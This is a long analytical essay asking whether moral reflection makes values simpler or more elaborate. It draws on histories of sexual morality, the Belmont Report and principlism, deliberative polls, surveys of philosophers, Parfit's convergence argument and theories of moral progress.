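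The wrongness of exploitation is harder to derive from consent. Suppose a rich man offers a destitute woman money for sex. She understands the offer, he won't harm her if she declines, and she will be better off if she accepts. Many people still think he wrongs her. They can say that poverty makes her choice unfree, but the same is true of a hungry labourer who signs a contract, and few people want to forbid him to work. If they object even when they regard her choice as free, they are relying on a separate principle, that one person should not profit from another's desperation. That principle is as old as the condemnation of usury, but it does not follow from consent or from the harm principle. Devlin foresaw this difficulty when he complained that "exploitation" was so elastic that it could cover almost any immorality involving two people.

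### Gods, ancestors and the dead

People have dropped much more than sexual rules. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that admirers of the expanding moral circle count the beings it took in and overlook those it left out. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state. Families in the ancient Near East gave their dead food and water through tubes in the graves, and rich people endowed masses to be said for their souls forever. Europeans dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them into brown paint. Today few people can name their great-grandparents, and courts are reluctant to enforce dead people's wishes that bind property forever.

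One reply is that people corrected a factual mistake. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, pointed out that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them. Someone who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice in the house has not become kinder. *The moral circle is not a circle*, a response to Gwern, similarly suggests that gods and ancestors "disappeared from the map" when people stopped believing in them. On this view, the duty to sacrifice was derived from a base principle that people still hold, perhaps gratitude towards benefactors or fear of powerful beings.

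Gwern thinks this reply assumes its conclusion, because it treats every widening as a moral advance and every narrowing as a discovery. Believers are still the majority in almost every country, yet they let developers build on sacred places. But Gwern also argues that most believers do not act as if their religion were true, which suggests that their factual beliefs did change.

The factual reply works well for gods but less well for the dead. Everyone agrees that a woman who died in 1900 existed and had wishes about her grave. Someone who thinks she can no longer know what happens to it might conclude that her wishes don't matter, but that is a moral inference. Many people who don't believe in an afterlife still keep promises to the dying. They seem to give the wishes of the dead less weight than their ancestors did, but Gwern's claim that there has never been a worse time to be dead goes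 too far. Few people would now accept paint made from corpses, and since 1990 American law has required museums to return Native American remains to their descendants.

Facts also cannot settle whether a fetus has a claim to life, because opponents and supporters of abortion can accept the same embryology and still disagree. In Britain, support for allowing an abortion when a woman decides on her own that she does not want the child rose from 37 per cent in 1983 to 76 per cent in 2022. Ruiz argues that withdrawing concern from beings or things without interests can be progress, but this standard of progress already assumes that only interests matter.

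The sexual prohibitions divide in a similar way. Contraception and paternity tests changed the facts behind some rules about family order. The prohibitions based on divine command are a more mixed case, because 53 per cent of British Catholics now see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, although their church teaches that they are wrong. Many of these Catholics have presumably kept their belief in God and revised their view of what he forbids, much as some American Protestants did with slavery. The rules based on honour weakened because fathers and their neighbours stopped thinking that a father's standing should depend on his daughter's love affairs, not because anyone discovered that such affairs left his reputation intact.

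### The four questions

The range of beings with moral claims narrowed where gods and spirits lost theirs, and many people came to exclude fetuses too. Among humans, the main change was in how much each person's wishes count. A wife's refusal of sex now counts against her husband, and in many countries a gay couple's wish to marry counts as much as anyone else's.

Medieval canon lawyers already required consent for a valid marriage. Lawmakers later extended the requirement to every sexual act and spelled out its conditions. The objection to exploitation is also old, but people now apply it to bosses, teachers and guards, whose sexual conduct would once have raised questions only about chastity.

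Purity, honour and the authority of fathers and husbands lost most of their influence in the countries surveyed, and some of the rules that rested on them disappeared. This is the clearest case so far of the pruning that Ngo's account predicts. However, the fall in acceptance since 2022 shows that some people had not given up the old judgements for good.

The harm principle, read as a demand for free and informed consent, implies most of present-day sexual morality. But anyone who adopts it as their only principle must accept polygamy among willing adults, sex between the brother and sister in Haidt's story, and the rich man's offer. Most people reject at least one of these.

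## People asked to reflect: a research-ethics commission, citizens' panels and philosophers

Some groups have had the task of reflecting on values, unlike most of the Britons who stopped condemning sex before marriage. These groups have had time, good information and people to argue with, which brings them closer to idealized reflection than any whole society has come. A US government commission spent four years looking for ethical principles for research on human subjects. Random samples of citizens have spent weekends studying policy questions, and academic philosophers argue about ethics for a living.

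### The Belmont Report

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied the course of untreated syphilis in several hundred poor black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The doctors misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. A press report exposed the study in 1972, and in 1974 Congress set up a National Commission and told it to identify the basic ethical principles that should underlie research on people. The eleven members included doctors, lawyers, two professors of ethics and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. They held a four-day discussion at the Belmont Conference Center in February 1976 and met monthly for nearly four years.

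Researchers already had codes of conduct, beginning with the one from the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors. The commissioners thought the rules in these codes often failed to cover complex situations, and that some conflicted. In *The Belmont Report* (1979) they offered three principles for writing, criticizing and interpreting such rules.

| Principle | What it asks | Application to research |
|---|---|---|
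| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who can't | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Do no harm, and maximize benefits while minimizing harms | Weighing risks against benefits |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Choosing subjects |

The commission's three principles are fewer than the rules in most codes, but each contains several ideas. Respect for persons requires both letting people make their own choices and protecting those less able to do so, and these requirements can conflict. Prisoners should be as free as anyone else to volunteer for an experiment, but prison may put them under pressure to volunteer. The commissioners called the choice between letting them volunteer and protecting them a dilemma. For justice, they listed five accepted ways to distribute things (equally, or by need, effort, contribution or merit)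 and did not choose between them. They also acknowledged that the principles could not settle every case beyond dispute.

A fixed ranking of the three principles would have added only about 2.6 bits, since there are six possible orders. The commissioners did not adopt one. If beneficence always came first, doctors could force people into useful experiments, and if consent always came first, nobody could do research on infants. The details went instead into federal regulations, which now have separate parts for pregnant women and newborns, prisoners, and children.

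### From three principles to fifteen

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp was on the staff of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects while he was writing a textbook with James Childress. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) applied similar principles to medicine as a whole and listed four: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not harming), beneficence (helping) and justice. Beauchamp and Childress separated not harming from helping because the duty not to harm can be stricter. For example, a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even to save another patient's life. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another, and then a doctor has to weigh them in the circumstances.

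UNESCO's member states adopted a Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights in 2005, with fifteen principles. Several of them follow from the older principles or are parts of them. Consent, confidentiality and the protection of people who can't consent come largely from respect for persons, and non-discrimination comes from justice. Respect for cultural diversity, solidarity among human beings, concern for future generations and protection of the biosphere are harder to derive. Someone could accept all four of Beauchamp and Childress's principles without caring whether a species goes extinct. The list is longer partly because its subject is wider, since the American commissioners were writing about experiments and the governments about medicine and the life sciences generally. A wider subject also explains some of the growth when governments extended their lists of human rights.

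The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert doubted that the items on the short lists were principles. In *A Critique of Principlism* (1990) they argued that Beauchamp and Childress's four principles work as chapter headings, which list topics for a doctor to consider without settling what she should do. "Be just" doesn't help a doctor choose between two patients who need the same ventilator unless she also has a theory of justice. Clouser and Gert also complained that the headings came from rival theories, with autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill and justice from Rawls, and that nothing connected them.

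By this report's yardstick, a heading that yields no judgements does not shorten a morality. Beauchamp and Childress replied that people make the principles more specific as they apply them, which implies that the full morality is longer than the list. The critics' alternative was not short either. Gert's account of common morality has ten rules, such as "do not deceive" and "keep your promises", and a procedure for deciding when someone may break one.

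### Agreement on cases

Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who advised them, drew a different lesson. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) they defended reasoning that starts from clear cases, such as an obvious act of cruelty, and moves by comparison to doubtful ones. They thought the commission had worked this way. Members who disagreed about religion and moral theory usually agreed on what to recommend about a particular kind of research, but gave different reasons when they explained their votes. The timing supports this account, because the commission issued its report on fetal research in 1975, before the Belmont meeting.

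Jonsen and Toulmin advocated the method they claimed to have seen the commission use, and Congress expected the commission to produce recommendations, which gave its members a reason to settle on something. Beauchamp accepted that discussing cases often brought the members together but thought they had also come to share the principles. The pattern still resembles Maritain's story about the delegates who agreed on human rights as long as nobody asked them why.

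The Institute of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) defends ethics commissions on the ground that their reasoning is not fundamentally different from moral philosophy. It compares their agreements to what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which a religious believer and a follower of Mill support the same conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own theory. Such a consensus can be stable, but, like the agreement on human rights, it does not reduce the number of underlying values.

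### Finding the line of disagreement

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Researchers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups with neutral moderators, question competing experts, and answer the interview questions again.

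One effect political scientists look for is single-peakedness, which means that the options can be placed along one line so that each person likes options less the further they lie to either side of their favourite. Suppose three people must choose between coal, gas and wind power. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between.

- Anna ranks coal first, then gas, then wind.
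- Ben ranks gas first, then wind, then coal.
- Carla ranks wind first, then coal, then gas.

Two of the three prefer coal to gas, two prefer gas to wind, and two prefer wind to coal, so majority voting produces a cycle. If the options are ordered coal, gas, wind, Anna's and Ben's preferences decline with distance from their favourites, which are coal and gas respectively. Carla breaks this pattern because she likes wind best but prefers coal to gas. If she preferred gas to coal, all three rankings would follow the pattern, and gas would beat both coal and wind.

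A shared line also makes a group's preferences easier to describe. Four options have 24 possible rankings, so it takes about 4.6 bits to state one person's ranking. Only eight of those rankings fit a given line, so each ranking takes three bits once everyone shares the line. For a hundred people, this cuts the total from about 458 bits to about 304, including the 3.6 bits needed to specify the line.

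List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation leads more people to rank options along a shared line, preferring each option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. They used nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. For each issue they found the ordering of options that fitted the most people's rankings, and compared the share it fitted before and after a weekend of deliberation. The average share rose from about 51 to 61 per cent, but the rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

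| Prior public attention | Issues | Share fitting one line, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The rise was larger among participants who finished the weekend knowing more, which suggests that learning contributed to it. List and colleagues expected little change on familiar issues because people had already discussed them. But each of those issues had three options, so some ordering of the options along a line always fits at least two-thirds of the people who rank them without ties. A share of 75 per cent is only about a quarter of the way from that minimum to 100 per cent, so it could still have risen a lot. On these issues the better-informed participants moved closer to a single line, while the less-informed moved further from one. Slavery, abortion and animal farming also became familiar controversies, so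 the results for electricity policy may be a poor guide to them.

Deliberation did not generally lead participants to agree on the answer. Their first choices became more concentrated in only four of the thirteen cases. In the poll for one Texas utility, 69 per cent of those with a clear first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, 51 per cent put energy conservation first and 29 per cent wind or solar, yet more of the participants' rankings were consistent with arranging the options along a single line.

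Coal, gas and wind form a line because people care about both cost and clean air, and the options that do better on one do worse on the other. Someone who favours coal may care about clean air too, but care more about her bills. The participants had simplified their disagreement without reducing the two values to one.

Later researchers have questioned how deliberation produces this order. Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, ran simulations in which deliberation tended to bring people closer to single-plateaued preferences, where a person can have several neighbouring options tied as favourites. They argue that such preferences need not reflect any agreement about what the issue is. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, repeated some of their simulations, then built a model in which people also discuss where the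 options stand on each dimension of the issue. This discussion reduced voting cycles and increased single-peakedness. Simulations can show that this mechanism would work, but not that real participants use it.

The changes may also be temporary. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) gave each of 216 people, mostly students, ten points worth half a euro each, to keep or give to a refugee organization. They decided alone, then in groups of three after an online chat, then alone again. In groups of only selfish members, people wanted to keep about 9.0 points at first, voted to keep 7.2 as a group, and chose to keep 8.6 when they were alone again. A chat of at most fifteen minutes is a much weaker test than a weekend, but the result shows that people can agree in a group without revising their values.

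*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants in deliberative polls choose between options that the organizers have fixed in advance. This is another limitation, because a participant who discovered a new concern could not add it to the questionnaire. The method can therefore detect simplification much more easily than elaboration.

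Members of citizens' assemblies have more freedom, because they write recommendations. Ireland's assembly considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, which since 1983 had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) cites the assembly's recommendation of repeal, which voters approved in a 2018 referendum, as an example of deliberation that changed the law. After five weekends of evidence and argument, the 99 members wanted a longer rule than the old one-sentence one. In 2017 they voted separately on thirteen possible grounds for abortion, and on how late in pregnancy each should apply. Support ranged from 99 per cent where the woman's life was at risk to 64 per cent for abortion without any restriction as to reason.

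### What philosophers believe

Professional philosophers have reflected for longer than any commission, and they have an incentive to find inconsistencies in each other's views. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One question was about the main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists hold that some duties bind even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the following shares of the 1,741 who answered.

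| View | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards this view only |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |
| Other | 34% | |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because people could choose several answers. No theory dominates the profession in these figures, but they can't show whether it is moving towards one, because the 2009 survey covered a different population and the organizers warn against comparing the two surveys directly.

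Other answers are more relevant to the complexity of value. Asked what makes a life go well, 53 per cent of the philosophers favoured an objective list, the view that several different things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Only 13 per cent favoured pleasure or other experiences alone. Seventy-seven per cent said they would not enter a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. Philosophers seem to share most people's objection to a future of brains in constant pleasure, and to have kept it after much more argument.

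They also keep pairs of judgements that a simple theory would force them to choose between. In the trolley cases, 63 per cent would divert the trolley to save the five, but 56 per cent would not push the man in front of it. Even with the least possible overlap between these groups, about a fifth of philosophers would hold both judgements. Many of them have presumably looked for a principle that explains the difference, as Ngo's account would predict, but they haven't given up either judgement for lack of one.

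Like the commissioners, philosophers agree more on some cases than on theory. About 82 per cent consider abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75 per cent consider capital punishment impermissible. No family of theories has half as much support as either view. But they are divided over eating meat, which 48 per cent accept, while 45 per cent lean towards vegetarianism or veganism.

### Parfit's mountain

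The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the disagreement over moral theories was partly an illusion. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

1. On the best version of Kant's view, everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everybody to accept.
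2. Everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best. Each person has strong impartial reasons to choose them, and Parfit argued that no one's reasons against them are decisive.
3. Other principles would make things go worse, usually at a heavy cost to somebody, who could not rationally choose them.
4. Kantians should therefore follow the principles that would make things go best, which is what rule consequentialists recommend.
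5. Contractualists such as Scanlon ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that these are the same principles again.

Scanlon's own example shows a difficulty for the argument. A technician, Jones, is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that the viewers' small disappointments can never add up to a reason to leave Jones there, however many millions are watching, because a principle has to be justifiable to each person separately. Parfit wanted Scanlon to drop this restriction and argue from outcomes instead, claiming that relieving someone much worse off matters more. The theories agree only after their supporters have revised them. In her reply to Parfit, the philosopher Susan Wolf doubted that the revised Kantian view keeps what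 attracted people to Kant.

Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it unifies only the test for wrong actions. To apply the test, people must know what makes things go best, and Parfit did not think pleasure was the only answer. A list of goods as long as Frankena's would fit his theory. His argument also leaves out virtue ethics, the most popular answer in the survey, and Singer's act consequentialism, which applies its principle to each decision rather than to a set of rules.

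Parfit could reply that the survey recorded labels, and that people with different labels might agree if each adopted the best version of their theory. He also thought that secular ethics was a young subject, so present disagreement was weak evidence about its future. That is reasonable, but it is also hard to be confident that the theories will converge when the subject is so young.

Philosophers are also an unusual group. Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* describes the respondents as mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia. In the survey, 67 per cent lean towards atheism, and 53 per cent favour socialism against 30 per cent for capitalism, so some of their agreement about abortion and punishment may come from a shared social background. The profession may also exaggerate disagreement, because objections to a theory are easier to publish than agreement with it. Students who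 find systematic theory pointless seldom become philosophers, so it is more significant that those who do have not settled on one system.

Philosophers' training doesn't guarantee stable judgements either. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read trolley cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Some had apparently chosen a principle to fit whichever judgement they made first.

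### Which level became simpler

The commissioners simplified the stated principles of research ethics. They also rejected the old assumption that researchers may choose poor ward patients or prisoners as subjects because they are easy to find. But they kept several considerations with no fixed order of priority, and the rules for particular groups of subjects became longer.

In the deliberative polls, disagreement became simpler in structure on issues that participants had not thought much about. The polls were not designed to count values. Citizens in Ireland, who had to state their own moral recommendations, drew more distinctions than the constitution had.

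Among philosophers, simplification happened within individual theories. A utilitarian can state her morality in one sentence, if she accepts everything that follows from it. But philosophers as a group hold several such theories, and about half of them describe a good life by listing several things that make it good.

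## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six historical cases mix simplification with elaboration, as did the groups asked to reflect. The table compares the cases on the four questions. Its entries describe laws and majority opinion, and in every country some people never accepted the change.

| Case | Scope or weight | New kind of consideration | Dropped | One principle, and what it leaves out |
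|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Africans' liberty gained weight, but not at once equal weight | Perhaps a worker's bargaining position | Rights over captives; inherited bondage | "Nobody may own a person"; leaves wages, land and votes open |
| Human rights | Old rights for more people, mostly on equal terms | Subsistence as a right; reasonable accommodation | Privilege of birth; a ruler's free hand with his subjects | Personhood; infants' equal standing, the special badness of pain |
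| Privacy | From households to the people in them | Perhaps data protection | Immunity of the household | Respect for persons; conventions supply nearly all the detail |
| Animals | More species, at uneven weights | Perhaps a claim to behave naturally | Sacrifice, baiting, animals as machines | Equal consideration; priority for humans, leaving wild animals alone |
| Ecosystems | From individuals to species and rivers, at low weight | Survival of a species | Wild predators as vermin | Leopold's land ethic; protection of individuals, humans included |
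| Sexual morality | Wives and gay couples gained weight; gods and fetuses lost it | None; people spelled out consent in more detail | Much of purity, honour and male authority | Harm and consent; objections to incest, polygamy and exploitation |
| Groups asked to reflect | Fairer choice of research subjects | In UNESCO's list, future generations and the biosphere | Convenience as a reason for choosing subjects | None adopted; each theory leaves out judgements its rivals keep |

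The columns suggest a four-part pattern, with exceptions to each part. The rule about who counts gets shorter, norms derived from older principles multiply, people give up some concerns altogether, and they agree most firmly on norms that lie between general theories and detailed rules.

### Who counts, and how much

The rule about which human beings count has become shorter. Lawmakers used to distinguish slaves from free people, noblemen from commoners and husbands from wives. Now they mostly write "everyone", and citizenship is the main distinction left.

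The rule has not become shorter for animals. Ruiz separates the width of the moral circle, meaning which beings have any standing, from its depth, meaning how much weight their interests receive. Singer's circle is shaped like a cylinder, because comparable interests weigh the same whoever has them. Kagan's circle and most people's are shaped like cones, because weight declines towards the edge. Ruiz uses the distinction to correct the usual story about women. Hardly any society gave women no standing at all, so the change was mainly in depth. The same is true of how most Christian writers regarded Africans.

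In geometric terms, the extra length comes from unevenness in the weights that people give to animals. We can describe a cylinder by its edge alone, and a smooth cone by its edge and a slope, which adds three bits if there are eight slopes to choose from. But the weights that people give to animals don't follow any slope. Pigs and dogs, for example, have similar mental abilities, but the law treats them very differently. We therefore have to list the weights one kind of animal at a time, which takes thirty bits for ten kinds and eight levels. A society could remove most of this complexity by making the weights follow a smooth slope, without counting animals as equal to people.

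Even giving each kind of being its own weight may be too simple. Ruiz thinks people have sometimes given beings such as plagues of insects or enemy soldiers negative weight, so that destroying them counted as good. A single number cannot represent how officials in New Zealand value possums, because they count a possum's death as good and its pain as bad.

The rule got shorter for humans but not for animals. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* attributes the expansion of the moral circle to moral understanding, the ability to judge which differences between beings are relevant. Most people now judge that sex and race are irrelevant to someone's basic claims, but still think species is relevant. Consistency alone can't make them change their minds, just as it couldn't refute a planter who thought victory in war was relevant.

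Ecosystems fit this part of the pattern worst. Including a river or a species makes the rule about who counts longer, because someone has to define the new member and its claims may conflict with those of beings already included. *Missing the Animal for the Forest?* (Serra Palao, 2026) discusses the limits of the rights-of-nature approach on these grounds.

### What people added and what they gave up

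Derived norms have multiplied in nearly every case, from Ashoka's calendar of fishing days to the federal regulations on research with prisoners. They would add almost no length if they followed entirely from the principle and the facts, but usually some part of them does not. Equality doesn't determine what counts as an "undue burden" on an employer, and respect for persons doesn't imply that drawn curtains matter. The parts that can't be derived are small compared with the rules that contain them.

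Sexual morality is a partial exception, because people dropped so many norms there that the new rules about consent may not make up for them. Ecosystems are an exception in the other direction, because the survival of species is the only clear case of a new concern that people hold for its own sake and that doesn't follow from an older principle. Even this case is disputed, since Norton would count love of a rare parrot among human interests. The cases show only one or two such additions in three centuries.

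Most entries in the "Dropped" column are powers that some people had over others because of birth or position. Masters lost them over slaves, husbands over wives, rulers over subjects and doctors over ward patients. We could describe these losses as a single change, in which people stopped accepting that rank gives one person authority over another. Some defenders of rank, such as the Southern clergy who admired the Christian household, had held it as a base principle. If so, the pruning reached a base principle but removed only ranks among humans, and people still ranked humans above animals.

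Purity doesn't fit this description, since a person can object to someone else's conduct as impure without gaining any power over them. Of the lost concerns, it also looks the most likely to return, given how quickly many American Republicans have gone back to condemning same-sex relations.

The table omits values that no reformer attacked, such as loyalty to friends, love of one's children, gratitude and courage. Nothing in the seven cases suggests that people value these less for their own sake. A history of reforms therefore exaggerates how much of morality has changed.

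### Where people agree

People tend to agree on norms such as "nobody may own a person", "nobody may torture" and "sex requires consent". They disagree about which theories might justify these norms and about how the norms apply to low wages, harsh interrogation or sex with someone who says yes while drunk. Maritain's delegates agreed on a list of rights but not on its basis, and philosophers agree more about early abortion than about moral theory.

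Some of this agreement may be shallow. Porphyry and most meat-eaters could both accept the rule against making animals suffer needlessly while disagreeing about which harms are needless. The rule against owning people is better evidence of agreement, because it forbids specific things that some people would find profitable. So when people agree on a norm, we should ask what it stops them from doing.

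On abortion, the middle level provides no agreement. Opponents and supporters both accept that killing the innocent is wrong and that people should control their own bodies. They disagree about whether the first norm covers a fetus and which norm takes priority.

Agreement might also be older than the reforms. Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that cultures have always shared basic evaluative dispositions and ways of cooperating, so they did not start out in disagreement and then converge. This is plausible for values like fairness and loyalty to one's group, but it can't be the whole explanation, because for most of recorded history societies agreed that slavery was permissible.

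### Lists of the kinds of progress

Philosophers who study moral progress have mostly given up looking for a single pattern. Buchanan and Powell begin with changes that almost any liberal reader would welcome and sort them into ten types. The last column, which is not part of their account, shows how their examples measure against the yardstick.

| Type of progress | Example | Length of the moral code |
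|---|---|---|
| Better compliance | More people refrain from killing because they think it wrong | Same |
| Better concepts | Sexual harassment; blame that depends on intent | Longer |
| Better understanding of virtues | Honour as integrity, not readiness to fight | Longer |
| Better motivation | Sympathy for strangers who suffer | Same |
| Better reasoning | Basic rights for women; patients' autonomy as well as their health | Either |
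| Demoralization | Lending at interest, interracial marriage | Shorter |
| Moralization | Duelling, unwanted advances at work | Longer, unless derived |
| Better understanding of moral status | Equality for Africans; higher status for great apes than for other animals | Either |
| Better understanding of morality itself | A being's standing no longer depends on its power to help or harm | Shorter |
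| Better understanding of justice | Duties to future generations | Longer |

Only two of the ten types reliably shorten a moral code. Better reasoning can shorten a code by removing inconsistencies or lengthen it by drawing distinctions, such as the one that writers on just war make between striking an enemy who is about to attack and striking one who might attack some day.

Buchanan and Powell count a change as moral progress in the full sense only if it exercises or improves people's moral capacities. Homicide in Europe has fallen about fiftyfold since the fifteenth century. If kings suppressed violence only to secure their own power, the initial fall was welcome but not moral progress in this sense. Buchanan and Powell also deny that progress needs an end point, so their theory doesn't predict whether morality will end up simple.

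They count some contractions of the moral circle as progress, such as when people stop attributing interests to sacred objects, rivers or mountains and doing so had harmed beings who do have interests. By that standard, laws that recognize the rights of rivers might be a mistake, but Ecuadorian judges would reject the standard.

Sauer's list in the same book has nine entries: well-being, equality, an expanding circle, a contracting circle, liberty and autonomy, fewer bad norms, more good norms, better compliance and better moral knowledge. He finds it striking that Buchanan and Powell omit gains in well-being as a separate type, since escaping hunger and disease mattered more than anything else to most people who have ever lived. He thinks the expanding circle is often a by-product of other improvements.

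Sauer simplifies the value of equality. Suppose one person has 10 units of income and another has 20, and a reform leaves both with 8. The reform helps nobody, and Sauer thinks it would be odious to call it an improvement in any respect. He concludes that reducing inequality is usually progress because most actual inequalities were unjustified and did harm, which makes equality a norm derived from other values. Someone who still thinks the original split is unfair in itself will see this as giving up a value rather than explaining it.

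Sauer also borrows a point from the economist Tyler Cowen, that growing wealth removes trade-offs. A poor farmer may have to choose between sending his daughter to school and getting the harvest in, but a rich one can hire help. Both may value education and food equally, though the richer farmer needs fewer rules about which comes first. If Cowen is right, a society's working morality can become simpler because its members get richer, without any reflection.

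Ruiz argues that anyone who explains all moral progress as an expanding circle faces a dilemma. If expansion means only giving standing to beings that lacked it, the explanation omits the demoralization of homosexuality, the development of the concept of consent, and the shift of weight from honour and purity towards harm and freedom. If expansion is defined broadly enough to include these changes, "expanding the circle" becomes another name for progress and no longer explains what the changes have in common. A defender could make the weaker claim that expansion is the most important kind of progress, and Ruiz accepts that it is historically very important.

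The dilemma matters because the expanding circle is the best picture that supporters of simplification have. If scope is only one dimension of moral change, then a simpler rule about scope is little evidence of whether people will come to care about fewer kinds of things. But a long list of types of progress doesn't refute simplification either, because a single value might justify every type. A utilitarian could welcome all ten of Buchanan and Powell's types on the ground that each tends to make lives go better.

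According to Sauer, the philosopher Jeremy Evans proposes using a population's welfare as a stand-in for moral progress, because welfare tends to rise along with cooperation, autonomy and political participation. This is useful for measurement, but things that rise together need not be the same, as with freedom and happiness.

### Deeper concepts and new problems

The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams offers a theory that seems to give more support to the view that reflection simplifies values. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she argues that people come to understand more fully the moral concepts they already have, such as justice and compassion, and never acquire fundamentally new ones. For example, people who applied equality only to relations among men came to see that nothing in the idea justified that limit.

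On this view the base principles stay the same and reform removes misunderstandings of them. But a deeper understanding of a principle can take longer to state. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) applies her theory to harm, which philosophers now define abstractly as a serious setback to a person's interests. This leaves somewhat open which interests count. Some want to include damage to the environment or to property, while others resist. The yardstick counts the definition towards the length of the code, so the code may have grown even though the word has stayed the same.

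Buchanan and Powell object that Moody-Adams gives no test for whether a concept is an old one better understood or a new one. Without a test, the consent that a wife now gives to each sexual act can be called either the same concept as the consent that medieval lawyers required at the altar or a new one, so either verdict about elaboration is possible. *The Right to Privacy* relied on the same freedom when it presented a new right as an old principle. *The dynamics of moral progress* questions Moody-Adams's separation of progress in beliefs from progress in practices, and argues that the two are deeply intertwined. The history of consent supports this, since judges and lawmakers settled much of what consent means by changing the rules.

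Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher of science, compares ethics to a technology. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) he suggests that our ancestors lived in small bands and cared about each other only some of the time, so they quarrelled constantly. They adopted rules to make up for these failures of altruism. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) sums up Kitcher's theory as the view that moral progress happens when such rules come to function better.

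But solving one problem creates others. Rules that let people specialize and trade made them more productive, and the new wealth brought inequality, which weakened the equal standing that had helped the bands cooperate. Ethics then had a new function that could conflict with the old one. Similarly, on a smaller scale, questions about wages and contracts arose only after slavery ended. Kitcher therefore measures progress by the problems a moral code has overcome and doesn't expect a final code. If he is right, a moral code should keep gaining parts, while rules whose problems have disappeared become obsolete, as some rules about legitimacy did after contraception and paternity tests.

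This theory depends on who decides what counts as a problem. A planter in 1830 and the people he enslaved would have disagreed about whether the problem was runaways or the planter himself. Kitcher's later work relies on a procedure, an ideal discussion among everyone affected. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines whether a good procedure could constitute progress rather than merely lead to it. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein (2025) raises a related doubt about the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who also judges progress by the process. He argues that her account can't support definite judgements unless it favours liberal values from the start.

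A problem-solving account also complicates the distinction between base principles and derived norms. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, argue that universal norms help large, anonymous societies cooperate, and that these norms work best when people follow them for their own sake. An observer might then explain equal rights as a derived norm that helps people cooperate, even though equal rights work best when people treat them as a base principle.

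### General values and specialized rules

Before philosophers drew up their lists, sociologists had offered an explanation of why simple principles and long rulebooks appear together. In *Societies* (1966) and *The System of Modern Societies* (1971), the American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that modern societies divide among several institutions the tasks that a single institution once performed. A peasant household, for instance, raised children and produced food and clothing until farms, factories and schools took over much of the work.

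A farming village can get by with concrete ideals, such as being an obedient son and keeping one's fields in order. These give no guidance to a nurse, a judge or a bus driver. Any values they all share have to be more abstract, such as doing one's job honestly and competently. Parsons called this value generalization. Each occupation also needs its own rules, because a nurse can't work out what to do with a patient's records from "honestly and competently" alone. On his account, the growing variety of occupations makes the shared values shorter and the specialized rules longer.

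This matches much of the table. Nineteenth-century lawmakers rarely spoke of a dignity belonging to everyone, and they had no treaties on disabled people. Parsons also expected resistance. He thought people attached to the older, concrete ideals would see the general version as an abandonment of real commitments, which is close to what Tony Perkins says about marriage.

But a more abstract value simplifies a morality only if the specialized rules follow from it. If a hospital's rules rest on separate concerns, and "dignity" is a label for all of them, then Clouser and Gert's criticism of bioethics applies to modern morality as a whole. Parsons was explaining how a complex society holds together, and a label may help hold it together as well as a principle would.

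The German sociologist Hans Joas uses the idea of value generalization to explain agreement on human rights. In *The Sacredness of the Person* (2013) he argues that people came to see every human being as sacred through experience and feeling as well as argument. Value generalization lets believers in different traditions recognize something in common, and they restate their own traditions' commitments in the process. He gives the Universal Declaration as an example, since its drafters did not base it on any single religion or philosophy. Joas thinks that values bind people only through particular stories and practices, so he doesn't expect the traditions to merge.

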